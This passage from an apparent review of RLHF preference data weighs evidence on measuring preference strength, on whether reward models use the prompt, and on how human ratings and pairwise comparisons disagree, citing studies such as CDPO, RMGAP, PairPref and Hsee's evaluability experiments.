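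### Do payments predict payments?

CDPO's average squared error in predicting payments on held-out judgements was 55.92% lower than DPO's. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that payments contain information about strength that the Bradley-Terry model does not capture. But a model trained on payments should predict them better than a model trained without payment data.

Some of the reduction may not require information about particular pairs. Suppose payments have a variance of s², and DPO's gaps have the same average and variance but are unrelated to the payments. DPO's average squared error would then be 2s². A model that predicted the average payment for every pair would have an error of s², or 50% less. A fairer test would compare how well the two models rank improvements by size.

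The payments also don't follow the logistic curve that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. This is weak evidence against the model, because it uses that curve to describe random errors in judging a single pair and makes no assumption about how strengths vary across thousands of different pairs.

### Do payments lead to better models?

In the most direct test, Whitfill and Slocum had annotators judge pairs of whole models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to weigh up. Annotators compared the responses, stated payments, and then chose between the two models. CDPO favoured a model the annotator liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 trials, compared with 83.3% for DPO.

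The two methods disagreed in 48 trials. The published percentages imply that CDPO alone was right in 32 and DPO alone in four, while in the other 12 the annotator liked both models equally. This is good evidence that stated payments help predict people's own trade-offs, though ordinary choices were usually enough to predict them. One reservation is that the researchers piloted several designs and expanded this one because its early results were promising.

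A second experiment simulated annotators with a reward model, which supplied the true scores for pairs of responses. DPO used only which response scored higher, while CDPO used the exact gap between the scores. The Mistral-7B model trained with CDPO gained about 50% more reward than the one trained with DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO model did after 14,000. Knowing the exact strength of a preference is useful, but human annotators can't supply it so precisely.

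The third experiment trained the same model on the human payments:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differed mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
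| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a public test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better where more was at stake and lost some accuracy on style, which fits the theory. But both models ranked responses hardly better than chance, and the researchers give no margins of error. The results also depended heavily on β, the weight of the drift penalty. At a β of 0.01, CDPO was right 65% of the time and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both were right only 34% of the time, worse than chance. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods were within half a point of each other. The experiment with three prompts therefore supports payments much more strongly than this one does.

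### Confidence, agreement and response time

An easier way to measure the strength of a preference is to use the labels many annotation screens already collect, which record whether a response is slightly or much better. Khorasani and colleagues tested whether these labels predict agreement between annotators. They took pairs from HelpSteer3 where all but one of the annotators preferred the same response, and checked whether the remaining annotator preferred it too. The remaining annotator agreed 96.35% of the time when the others had expressed only slight preferences, and 100% of the time when their preferences were stronger. Stated strength therefore predicts agreement, but they acknowledge that this could reflect either a larger gap between the responses or less random error.

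Labels for preference strength have so far helped training only a little. Khorasani and colleagues required a larger score gap for stronger preferences. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the resulting responses beat DPO's on 54.8% of 800 prompts, as judged by a reward model. With a 1-billion-parameter model, they beat DPO's on only 50.6%. The researchers' full method, which also corrected for response length and differences between prompts, won 65.3% with the larger model. Another method that corrects for length but uses no strength labels won 58.9%.

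Kaufmann and colleagues compared three signals of preference strength on a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Their method sorts comparisons by apparent strength and trains the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. Using agreement among the annotators improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Stated strength added 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response time didn't help. The most useful signal was how often people chose each response, which the Bradley-Terry reply also relies on. This supports paying several people to judge each pair, but they may all agree about a trivial difference.

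Response time has the best theory behind it. Psychologists often model a choice as a process in which evidence drifts towards one option, with random wobbles, until it reaches a boundary. If v is the speed of the drift, which reflects how much better one option is, and b is the distance to the boundary, then for one person judging one pair

b × average choice = v × average time

where a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. If annotators always choose the same option, the average choice stays at 1, but doubling v still halves the time. Response times can therefore distinguish large gaps when frequencies no longer can.

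Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together reveal a population's average preference, even if each anonymous person makes just one choice. The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, or level of caution. Under that assumption, adding response times removes the minimum loss that Gölz and colleagues found for choices alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar model to show how response times can help a reward model adapt to people it hasn't seen before.

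Echenique and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The method's estimates were slightly closer to the average of the participants' individual preferences than estimates from choices alone (a similarity of 0.998 versus about 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match). Choosing between two sums takes little reading, but people comparing chatbot responses spend much of their time reading. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the extra questions on their annotators' screens also obscured the signal.

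Even a perfect measurement of v would show only how quickly evidence builds up relative to random variation, which is again a ratio of gap to error. An annotator may take no longer to reject a response with a misspelt word than one that recommends a dangerous dose.

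## Do models trained on comparisons learn to judge a response against its prompt?

Correct spelling helps a response under almost any prompt, whereas a two-line legal definition suits a lawyer better than a teenager. One can write this difference into the score by splitting it into three parts:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)

Here a(x) is the part due to the prompt, which is the prompt offset. The part due to the response alone, b(y), is the same whatever the prompt. The last part, c(x, y), is the fit between prompt and response, and it comes closest to appropriateness. For two responses to the same prompt,

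r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [b(y₁) − b(y₂)] + [c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)]

The offset cancels, and annotators' choices depend only on the sum of the two remaining gaps. Comparing the same pair again under the same prompt improves the estimate of that sum but doesn't separate the two gaps.

Suppose a model has written a formal and a casual explanation of armed robbery. The formal one scores 3 points higher than the casual one for a lawyer drafting court documents, but 1 point lower for a youth worker preparing a talk for teenagers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators pick the formal explanation 95% of the time for the lawyer and 27% of the time for the youth worker.

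A developer who has only the lawyer's prompt sees the 95% and can't tell where it comes from. The formal explanation may simply be better by 3 for everyone, in which case it would win 95% of comparisons for teenagers too. Or it may be better by 1 for everyone, with another 2 because it fits the lawyer's request. The teenagers' prompt settles this. Subtracting one gap from the other, 3 − (−1) = 4, removes the response-only part as well as the offset, and leaves the change in fit. Dividing the 4 equally between the prompts gives a fit gap of 2 in each direction and a response-only gap of 1. (The equal division is a convention, since choices show only how fit changes from one prompt to another.)

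Comparisons can show whether a response fits its prompt only if similar contrasts, such as formal versus casual, recur under different prompts. The clearest evidence is a prompt that reverses the winner. A fall in the win rate from 95% under one prompt to 70% under another would be enough in principle, but developers usually record one choice per pair, so they don't see a win rate. If formal beats casual under every prompt in the data, a model can predict every winner by scoring the responses without using the prompt.

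### A reward model that ignores the prompt

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the better-suited explanation always wins:

| Prompt | Formal explanation | Casual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| For a lawyer | Wins | Loses |
| For teenagers | Loses | Wins |

A reward model that ignores the prompt has to score the same explanation higher for both prompts. If the two prompts are equally common, it is right 50% of the time. If nine prompts in ten come from lawyers, it can be right 90% of the time by always scoring the formal explanation higher.

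A reward model that scores the two explanations equally has an average training penalty of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). On the unbalanced data, scoring the formal explanation higher by log 9, or 2.2, cuts this to 0.33 without any use of the prompt. Only one example in ten then pushes the model to use the prompt. If the developer later tests the model on equal numbers of lawyers and teenagers, its accuracy falls back to 50%.

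Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that ordinary training does little to prevent a reward model from ignoring the prompt. Nearly every pair of responses in a dataset is different, so the model can reduce its training penalty by using the responses alone to raise the chosen one's score relative to the rejected one's. Length is a familiar shortcut. In a collection of 700,000 comparisons that several of the studies below used, about 60% of the chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones, so always picking the longer response would beat guessing.

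Judging a response without its prompt is sometimes reasonable, because people prefer clear and correct answers under most prompts. A reward model also starts as a language model trained on enough legal documents and talks for teenagers to distinguish them. The algebra shows that training on comparisons doesn't require the model to use this ability, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

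### Keeping the responses and changing the prompt

Mao and colleagues used QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong reward model, to measure the gaps in reward between chosen and rejected responses from two of its training datasets. They then replaced each prompt with random ones from the same data. The gaps stayed centred near their original values, so most of each gap seems to have come from the responses alone. However, the right gap after such a swap isn't obvious, because two answers about a dog's skin are both useless to someone who asked for chili recipes, but one may still be better written.

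A fairer test uses prompts for which the right answer is known to change. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is such a test for reward models, and the armed robbery example comes from it. Language models first wrote four responses to each request, in styles that clearly differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then read all four and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best of the four. The short, formal explanation got a prompt about preparing documents for a criminal case, and the long, casual one got a prompt about a community safety workshop for teenagers. Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of every prompt. The finished test has 1,097 sets of four responses and 13,164 prompts.

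With this design, a reward model gains nothing by scoring one style higher than others. Each response is the right answer to its own prompt and a wrong answer to the other three, so a model that did not use the prompt would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right. It would pick the same response for every prompt, so it would choose the best of the four only 25% of the time.

| Model | Correct in pairs | Picked the best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
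|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a conventional reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, a general language model asked to rank the responses | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, scored through its DPO version | 55.4% | 31.1% | Under 60% |
| Prompt ignored (by calculation) | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The models in the first two rows were the most accurate of the 24 tested, at comparing pairs and at picking the best of four. A reward model would also score 70% if it judged fit perfectly in 40% of the pairs and ignored the prompt in the rest. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B was right 50.01% of the time.

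The last column shows that the prompt affects the scores of the conventional reward models in the test, although partly through its wording rather than through what the user needs. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the responses identically however the user worded the request, but none of these models kept the same ranking more than about 60% of the time.

Language models wrote the prompts and responses and decided which response suited which prompt, while people inspected a random fifth of the data. Some of the missing 30 points may therefore come from labeling errors. The test also measures only part of appropriateness. Its safety questions sound alarming but are harmless, and Zhou and Li removed any set that contained a standard refusal. A reward model could therefore do well on *RMGAP* and still fail to favor a refusal when a request calls for one.

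### Assistants that choose well and write badly

The same design works for testing the chatbots that people use. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,227 pairs of situations. In both situations of a pair, the chatbot gets the same request and the same stored note about the user's tastes, but following the note is sensible in only one.

In one example, the note records that the user thinks only mouth-numbingly spicy food is worth ordering. The user asks what to order at a noodle shop, once when eating alone and once when sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The assistant chooses from the same four replies both times: one suggests a hot pot with extra chilies, one suggests a milder hot pot and acknowledges the change, one suggests a mild beef noodle soup, and one is an unrelated remark about pizza delivery. To succeed on the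 pair, the assistant must pick the extra chilies for the solo dinner and either of the milder dishes for the shared one, so picking the same reply twice fails.

The success rate ranged from 23.6% for Grok 4.6 to 66.4% for Claude Opus 5, and the other six assistants scored between 54% and 60%. Lu and colleagues also tested five of the assistants without the situations. Without them, these five showed almost no tendency to follow the note in the right case rather than the wrong one, so they had been using the situations when they were included, and not just clues in the replies.

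When the assistants had to write their own answers, they succeeded on only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. In 71% to 92% of pairs, they followed the note in both situations. Each assistant did this about as often on the pairs where it had chosen correctly from the four replies. With a stricter instruction, which pointed out that a true preference may not apply, GPT-6 Astra followed the note both times in 54% of pairs instead of 71%, and its success rate rose from 17.9% to 26.8%.

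Some of the failures are debatable. One user drinks only hand-poured coffee but has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from the four replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it advised skipping the urn and buying coffee elsewhere later. The AI judge counted this as a failure, though a user that particular about coffee might welcome the advice. The written results also leave out answers that gave one suggestion for each situation without committing to either, which a user might find helpful.

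These assistants had been through many kinds of training, so their results can't be attributed to pairwise comparisons. But they were much better at choosing the fitting reply from four candidates than at writing one. That gap matters to anyone who relies on a reward model, because a reward model can only reward a fitting reply if the language model writes it.

### Wrong prompts and reversed contexts

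In 2024 two groups tried to add the reversals that ordinary preference data lack. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, collected no new human choices but paired prompts with responses to other prompts and labelled the resulting comparisons by rule. A response written for the prompt beats one written for a different prompt, even if annotators had originally rejected the first and chosen the second. Two responses written for other prompts tie.

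Under these rules, the answer about the scratching dog beats the chili recipe when the user asks about the dog and loses to it when the user asks about chili. Length and bold type can't explain both results, because both comparisons use the same two responses. Liu and colleagues trained a first reward model on the original 700,000 comparisons, used it to discard the new examples that were already easy for it, and trained a second model on the remaining 2.4 million.

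Accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which reward models pick the better of two responses, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the improvement came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 responses, the average length of their picks fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, which is good evidence that the first model had been rewarding length. But a model learns from the rules only whether a response is on the right topic. Both explanations of armed robbery are on topic for the lawyer, so a model can't learn from wrong prompts which one the lawyer needs.

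Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) studied this finer kind of fit in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples, each with a prompt, two responses and a context that determines which response is better. Each context is paired with another that reverses the choice. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. In one context, the better essay uses verified facts about nutrition and history, and in the other, the better one considers the economic effect on the food industry.

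The existing models that Pitis and colleagues tested made better choices when given the context, but didn't take full account of it. After training on the reversals, a model with 7 billion parameters did better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama 3 70B on the datasets they tested. They deliberately made the examples easy, so that the right answer would be clear once the context was known, but real requests are often less explicit.

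They also prove that the error in a predicted score gap is at most the error the model would make if it were given the true context, plus the error from inferring the wrong context. Suppose a reward model scores both explanations of armed robbery perfectly for any named audience, but treats a teenager's question as a lawyer's. It predicts that the formal explanation leads by 3 when that explanation should trail by 1, and the whole error of 4 comes from inferring the wrong audience.

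### Training on the same comparisons in a different order

Mao and colleagues tried to get more from the existing data. Their method measures how much of each gap comes from the responses alone, and delays training on pairs where that part already strongly favours the chosen response. To find the prompt-free gap d between two responses, it considers the prompts that could plausibly have produced them and solves

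average over those prompts of σ(gap under the prompt − d) = 1/2

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. After subtracting d, the reward model favours neither response until it knows the prompt. In the armed robbery example the gaps are 3 and −1. If the two prompts are equally likely, d is 1, which leaves 2 in each direction for fit, as before.

The value of d depends on how common each kind of prompt is. If nine in ten prompts come from lawyers, d rises to about 2.8, and the method treats nearly all of the formal explanation's lead as prompt-free. So d measures the lead a reward model could assign without using the prompt, given a particular mix of prompts, rather than a fixed quality of the response. This is useful for deciding what to train on next.

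In an experiment with 300,000 comparisons and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Mao and colleagues' method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 72% to 82%, while Liu and colleagues' method reached 77%. In a smaller test with a 1-billion-parameter model and data in which the longer response won 80% of the time, Mao and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%.

In another test, they took half of a preference dataset and added a second copy of each comparison with the winner and loser swapped. To justify the swap, they added an instruction to the prompt, asking for the shortest possible response if the longer one had originally won and for the longest possible otherwise. A model that took the instruction into account could learn both versions without conflict, but ordinary training didn't produce such a model. The trained model's accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4%, compared with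 52.0% for a model trained without the swapped copies, and it leaned strongly towards responses that had originally lost.

The method brought accuracy back to 51.6%, but it did so by giving priority to the original comparisons, and RewardBench doesn't focus on instructions about length. The model may have recovered by avoiding the swapped copies rather than by learning to follow the instruction.

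### Recovering the prompt from the response

A method from April 2026 gets its information about fit from outside the comparisons. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026; a different Lu from the one behind *PairPref*) start from the idea that it should be possible to work out a prompt from a response that addresses it. They represent each prompt as a list of numbers taken from inside a language model, and train a small decoder to predict those numbers from the response. The training data contain 20,000 prompts, each with four responses from different sources, so the decoder benefits from the content all four share rather than from any one writer's quirks.

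The decoder's error, s, then serves as a measure of poor fit. It enters the reward model's training penalty like this:

loss = −log σ( [r(chosen) − r(rejected)] + k [s(chosen) − s(rejected)] )

where k sets its weight. Suppose the chosen response leads by 1. Ordinary training would push the scores further apart with a strength of 0.27, which is one minus the implied chance of the right choice. If the chosen response also reveals its prompt better, so that the second term is −1, the strength rises to 0.50. If it reveals the prompt worse and the second term is +1, the strength falls to 0.12. In the ideal case the result is the ordinary score minus k times the decoder's error, so the method amounts to adding a separate estimate of fit.

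To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues had a model rewrite 300 chosen responses to be longer or more flattering without changing the facts. The decoder's error was lower for the original in 87.7% of cases. But when it compared chosen responses with rejected ones, it favored the chosen response only 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. They interpret this as evidence that the decoder adds something that human choices don't contain. It also means that the decoder's error doesn't predict which of two ordinary responses people would prefer. In addition, a false answer on the right topic may reveal its prompt as well as a true one.

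For a 9-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%, slightly above the 85.9% for the paper's version of Liu and colleagues' method. For a 2-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues' method scored a point higher. A more direct test compared two long versions of the same response, one of which drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary reward model scored the on-topic version higher exactly half the time, and the new one did so 64.2% of the time. When the versions differed only in length, the ordinary model favoured one length in about three quarters of pairs, while the new one showed nearly no preference.

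This approach handles refusals poorly. "I can't help with that" contains almost no information about the prompt, so the decoder scores it as a poor fit even when it is the right response. Lu and colleagues turn off the extra term when the chosen response looks much more off-topic than the rejected one, which affects about 7% of the data. Even so, the larger model's accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%.

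### Is the data or the training at fault?

Training explains some of the failures. Mao and colleagues improved accuracy by ten points without adding any comparisons, so ordinary training had not used all the useful information in the data. In their swapped copies, the prompts stated the reason for every reversal, but the model still relied on the responses, which also suggests a problem with training. But that model was very small, and a larger one might have used the instruction.

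Size alone doesn't seem to be enough, since a general model with 235 billion parameters did no better on *RMGAP* than a reward model with 8 billion. But the two were trained differently, and the benchmark can't show which differences in training mattered. Pitis and colleagues' small model did well, which suggests that training on suitable reversals can make up for a large difference in size, at least when the context is explicit.

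No training method can recover a situation that nobody wrote down. Pitis and colleagues note that annotators typically agree on only about 65% of comparisons, and suggest that many are filling in missing details about the user. One annotator may imagine a doctor asking a medical question while another imagines a worried parent. If they choose differently, their choices will look like a disagreement about the responses, even though they disagreed about who was asking. The developer would have to add the missing detail to the prompt or ask the annotators whom they had in mind.

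## Do people give the same verdict when they rate one response and when they compare two?

People often reach a different verdict when they compare two responses than when they rate each one alone. An annotator might give response A a 5 and response B a 3, then choose B when the two appear side by side, which shouldn't happen if each response has a fixed score in the annotator's mind. Psychologists found this inconsistency long ago in judgments of job candidates, consumer goods and gambles, and more recent studies have found it for chatbot responses. People also contradict themselves when the format stays the same, so it is hard to tell how much of the inconsistency comes from the change in format.

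### Judging options together and apart

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one, and all of them stated the salary they would pay. A later review, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, gives the average offers:

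| | Candidate with more experience | Candidate with better grades |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw only one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The $2,000 lead among students who saw both candidates could be due to chance, but the change between the two rows is too large to be. Everyone answered in dollars, so the reversal came from whether students saw the candidates together or apart, which Hsee calls joint and separate evaluation. He argues that students knew what a good grade was but couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot unless they saw it next to 10.

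If this is right, giving people the missing information should remove the reversal. To test this, Hsee asked 202 students what they would pay for two CD players, one with less distortion and one that held more discs. Students who saw both offered more for the player with less distortion ($228 against $204), while those who saw only one offered more for the player that held more discs ($256 against $212). Other students also learned the range of distortion among players on the market. They offered more for the player with less distortion whether they saw both ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177).

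Another experiment shows how little a single rating can mean without such information. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10, given her score on an unfamiliar exam. Students with no other information gave an average rating of 5.1 to an applicant who scored 1,100 and 5.8 to one who scored 1,400. Students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best gave average ratings of 3.0 and 8.3. When students knew only that the average score was 1,250, their ratings depended mostly on whether the applicant scored above or below it.

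Some qualities of a chatbot response are also hard to judge without another response to compare it with. An annotator who knows little about drugs might rate a response highly even though it calls ibuprofen safe with blood-pressure tablets, because nothing in it looks wrong. The omission is obvious next to a response that mentions the interaction. But a comparison can also draw attention to differences that hardly matter to a user who sees only one response, such as whether it lists six suggestions or eight.

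### Preferences made on the spot

Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that preferences are "often constructed—not merely revealed" when somebody asks for them. Much of his evidence comes from gambles. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, people considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- Safer bet: 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips, and 1 in 12 to lose 24.
- Long shot: 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips, and 10 in 12 to lose 5.

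Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did so.

Slovic explains this partly by saying that people give more weight to the features that match the question. People asked for a price focus more on the amounts of money, while people asked to choose focus more on the chance of winning. In a later experiment, replacing cash prizes with things like restaurant dinners cut the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%.

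Choosing also seems to favour the feature people consider most important. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a value that made the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. If annotators behave similarly, comparisons may give more weight to the main criterion in their instructions than ratings do.

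Economists tried to eliminate the reversals with larger stakes and clearer instructions, and mostly failed. The reversals did disappear in experimental markets where people made repeated decisions, got feedback and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who are paid to compare chatbot responses usually work without such feedback or penalties.

Slovic's view applies best to choices that are complex and unfamiliar. An annotator probably has no existing preference between two explanations of a topic they have never thought about. But they may already firmly believe that a chatbot should not recommend a dangerous dose for a baby.

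### The same people, rating and comparing

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how much the format matters for chatbot responses by having the same people judge the same material in both formats. The material was 720 prompts with two responses each, drawn equally from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic's preference data. The 33 annotators were students in a graduate computer science course who had an hour of training, and two of them judged each item. In one task they rated single responses from 1 to 5. In the other they saw both responses, chose the better one or neither, and, if they chose one, marked whether it was a little or much better. The tasks took place at different times, with the items in a different order. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately did not define the word.

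Two ratings also imply a choice, since the response with the higher rating should win. The researchers compared these implied choices with the actual ones:

| Verdicts compared | Same | One was "no preference" | Opposite | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, rating and comparing | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.50 |
| Two people, both comparing | 59% | 22% | 19% | 0.40 |
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0.38 |

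People therefore gave the same verdict in both formats 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as agreeing with anything. These percentages are hard to interpret alone, because random answers would also agree fairly often. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The weighted version penalises large disagreements more. If one counts opposite verdicts as 1 and a verdict against "no preference" as 1/4, the observed disagreement in the first row is

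0.12 + 0.28/4 = 0.19

When comparing responses, annotators chose the first 43% of the time, the second 37%, and neither 20%. Someone who answered twice at random in those proportions would give opposite verdicts 32% of the time and say "no preference" exactly once another 32% of the time, so the disagreement expected by chance is 0.32 + 0.32/4 = 0.40. The observed disagreement is 0.19, which makes kappa 1 − 0.19/0.40, or about 0.52. The published figure is 0.50, probably because the ratings implied slightly different proportions. Random answers would also have scored 68% on the lenient measure, so the observed 88% is only 20 points above chance.

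Dsouza and Kovatchev also measured how well two annotators agreed on the full scales, which record how good a response was for ratings and how much better it was for comparisons. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. They found no evidence that comparisons are easier or less ambiguous, although that belief was a main reason for using them. The two scales have different steps, so a gap of 0.05 doesn't show that ratings are better either. The annotators rated only about 80 responses each, and someone who rates thousands may find it harder to keep a steady standard.

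#### Did the format or the person matter more?

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's full data, one person's verdicts in the two formats agreed better (0.50) than two people's verdicts in the same format (0.38 or 0.40), so changing the annotator altered verdicts more than changing the question. The order reversed only after Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the items on which annotators disagreed most, which naturally raises agreement between annotators. They cite the reversed result in concluding that ratings and comparisons may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing.

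They also found that people disputed different items in each format. They called an item ambiguous if its two annotators were at least three points apart, which happened for 9.8% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no items in common) to 1 (identical sets). Two unrelated sets of this size would score roughly 0.11 to 0.15, so the sets were only weakly related.

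The researchers infer that an item's difficulty depends more on the format than on the item itself. That would mean a developer can't find the hard cases once and use the same list for both ratings and comparisons. However, whether two people's ratings differ by three points is partly luck. If the annotators had rated the same responses again a month later, they might have disagreed about different ones, even with the format unchanged.

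### An earlier study with different people in each format

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), a study Bansal led before his cross-prompt experiment, collected ratings and comparisons of responses written by Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. On 500 pairs of responses, the verdict implied by people's ratings differed from their verdict in the comparison 59.4% of the time. When GPT-3.5 Turbo judged 42,000 pairs, its two verdicts differed 58% of the time.

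In most of these differences, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Among people, this happened in 45% of pairs, and the two formats favoured opposite responses in only 14.2%. Ties are likely on a 1-to-7 scale when most responses are decent, and about 80% of the responses in this study scored above 4. The study also used 13 crowdworkers for the ratings and 13 others for the comparisons, so differences between people could appear as differences between formats.

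A fairer yardstick is how well people agreed within a single format. To measure this, Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparison against the majority view of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, the agreement between ratings and comparisons is 40.6% plus half of 45%, or about 63%. The shift from ratings to comparisons therefore caused no more disagreement than the shift from one annotator to the others. (One might have expected better agreement across formats, since both sides combined the views of three people, so the format may still have had some effect.)

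A smaller test changed only whether a rival response was present. Annotators rated two responses side by side, still from 1 to 7, and Bansal and colleagues compared these ratings with those of single responses. The implied verdicts again differed 58% of the time. Hsee's experiments used the same contrast, with the scale unchanged. However, Bansal and colleagues didn't repeat the single ratings to see how often those would differ from each other.

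They suggest that people attend to different qualities when they rate one response than when they compare two. According to their summary, people gave higher ratings to denser responses but favoured accuracy when they compared. In one of their detailed examples, though, people preferred the denser response in the comparison but gave it a lower rating. Individual explanations like these do not yet establish a rule about how the format changes people's priorities.

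#### Do the differences carry over to models?

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts, and had people judge the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people compared responses, Alpaca's ordinary responses won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks won 39.2%, and the comparison model's picks won 45.1%. When people rated responses instead, the ratings model's picks improved on the ordinary responses by about 5 points and the comparison model's picks by about 4.

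People who compared responses clearly preferred the model trained on comparisons, but people who rated responses saw almost no difference between that model and the one trained on ratings. The results therefore support only half of the researchers' conclusion that each way of evaluating favours the model trained in the same way. Ratings also produce more ties, which shrink any gap between models because each tie counts as half a win. A developer who tests with comparisons may still overestimate the advantage of training on them.

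### Noise, one quality or two?

Ratings and comparisons could differ for at least three reasons. People may make random errors, in which case asking the same question twice would produce just as many contradictions. Both formats may measure the same quality, but one less well, as when students who saw a single CD player couldn't tell whether its distortion was low. Or people may value different things when they rate and when they compare, in which case even perfectly careful annotators would contradict themselves.

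Repeated judgements could separate random error from the other two explanations. Each annotator would rate the same responses twice and compare them twice, with enough time between sessions to forget the earlier answers. A standard correction for unreliable measurements then gives

corrected agreement = agreement across formats / √(agreement between repeated ratings × agreement between repeated comparisons)

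Suppose agreement across formats is 0.50, as in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study. If people agree with themselves at only 0.50 when they repeat a format, the corrected figure is 1, and random error explains all the disagreement between formats. If they agree with themselves at 0.80, the corrected figure is about 0.63, and the formats measure different things.

Neither study included such repeats. Random error is a serious possibility, because people in the chatbot memory study described earlier repeated only 68% of their choices even when the format stayed the same.

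#### A rough estimate from the existing data

One can get part of the way by using a second person in place of a repeat. Dsouza and Kovatchev pooled the four verdicts on each item, from two people in two formats, and found an overall agreement of 0.40 on a measure closely related to kappa. Four verdicts form six pairs, and the table above gives the agreement for four of them: 0.40 for two people comparing, 0.38 for two people rating, and 0.50 for each person's own two verdicts. If the six pairs average 0.40, the remaining two, in which one person rates and the other compares, must average about

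(6 × 0.40 − 0.40 − 0.38 − 0.50 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.31

Correcting this for unreliability gives 0.31 / √(0.40 × 0.38), or about 0.8. On this estimate, the opinions people share when they rate are mostly the same as those they share when they compare. With 720 items, the estimate could easily be off by 0.2, so the true value might be 1, or it might be low enough that the difference between the two formats matters. The estimate also leaves out individual tastes, which could depend more on the format.

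#### What repeats could not settle

A corrected figure well below 1 could still mean either that one format measures quality badly or that people value different things in each. Hsee's experiment with CD players suggests a way to tell which. Before annotators rate single responses, a developer could show them examples that range from very bad to excellent. If their ratings then agree more closely with their comparisons, they were using the same standard in both formats but lacked the information to apply it to single responses. If a gap remains, they probably judge by different standards.

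Stable answers would not settle Slovic's question either. Some of the gamblers kept to their inconsistent choices and prices even though this let the experimenters repeatedly take money from them. People may construct a preference the same way every time, so an answer they repeat may not have existed before they were asked.

### Failing to notice a swapped choice

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) seems to raise a deeper doubt about whether annotators have preferences at all. Fifty participants recruited through the website Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked why they had picked it. On four trials per person, Wu secretly swapped in the rejected response, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

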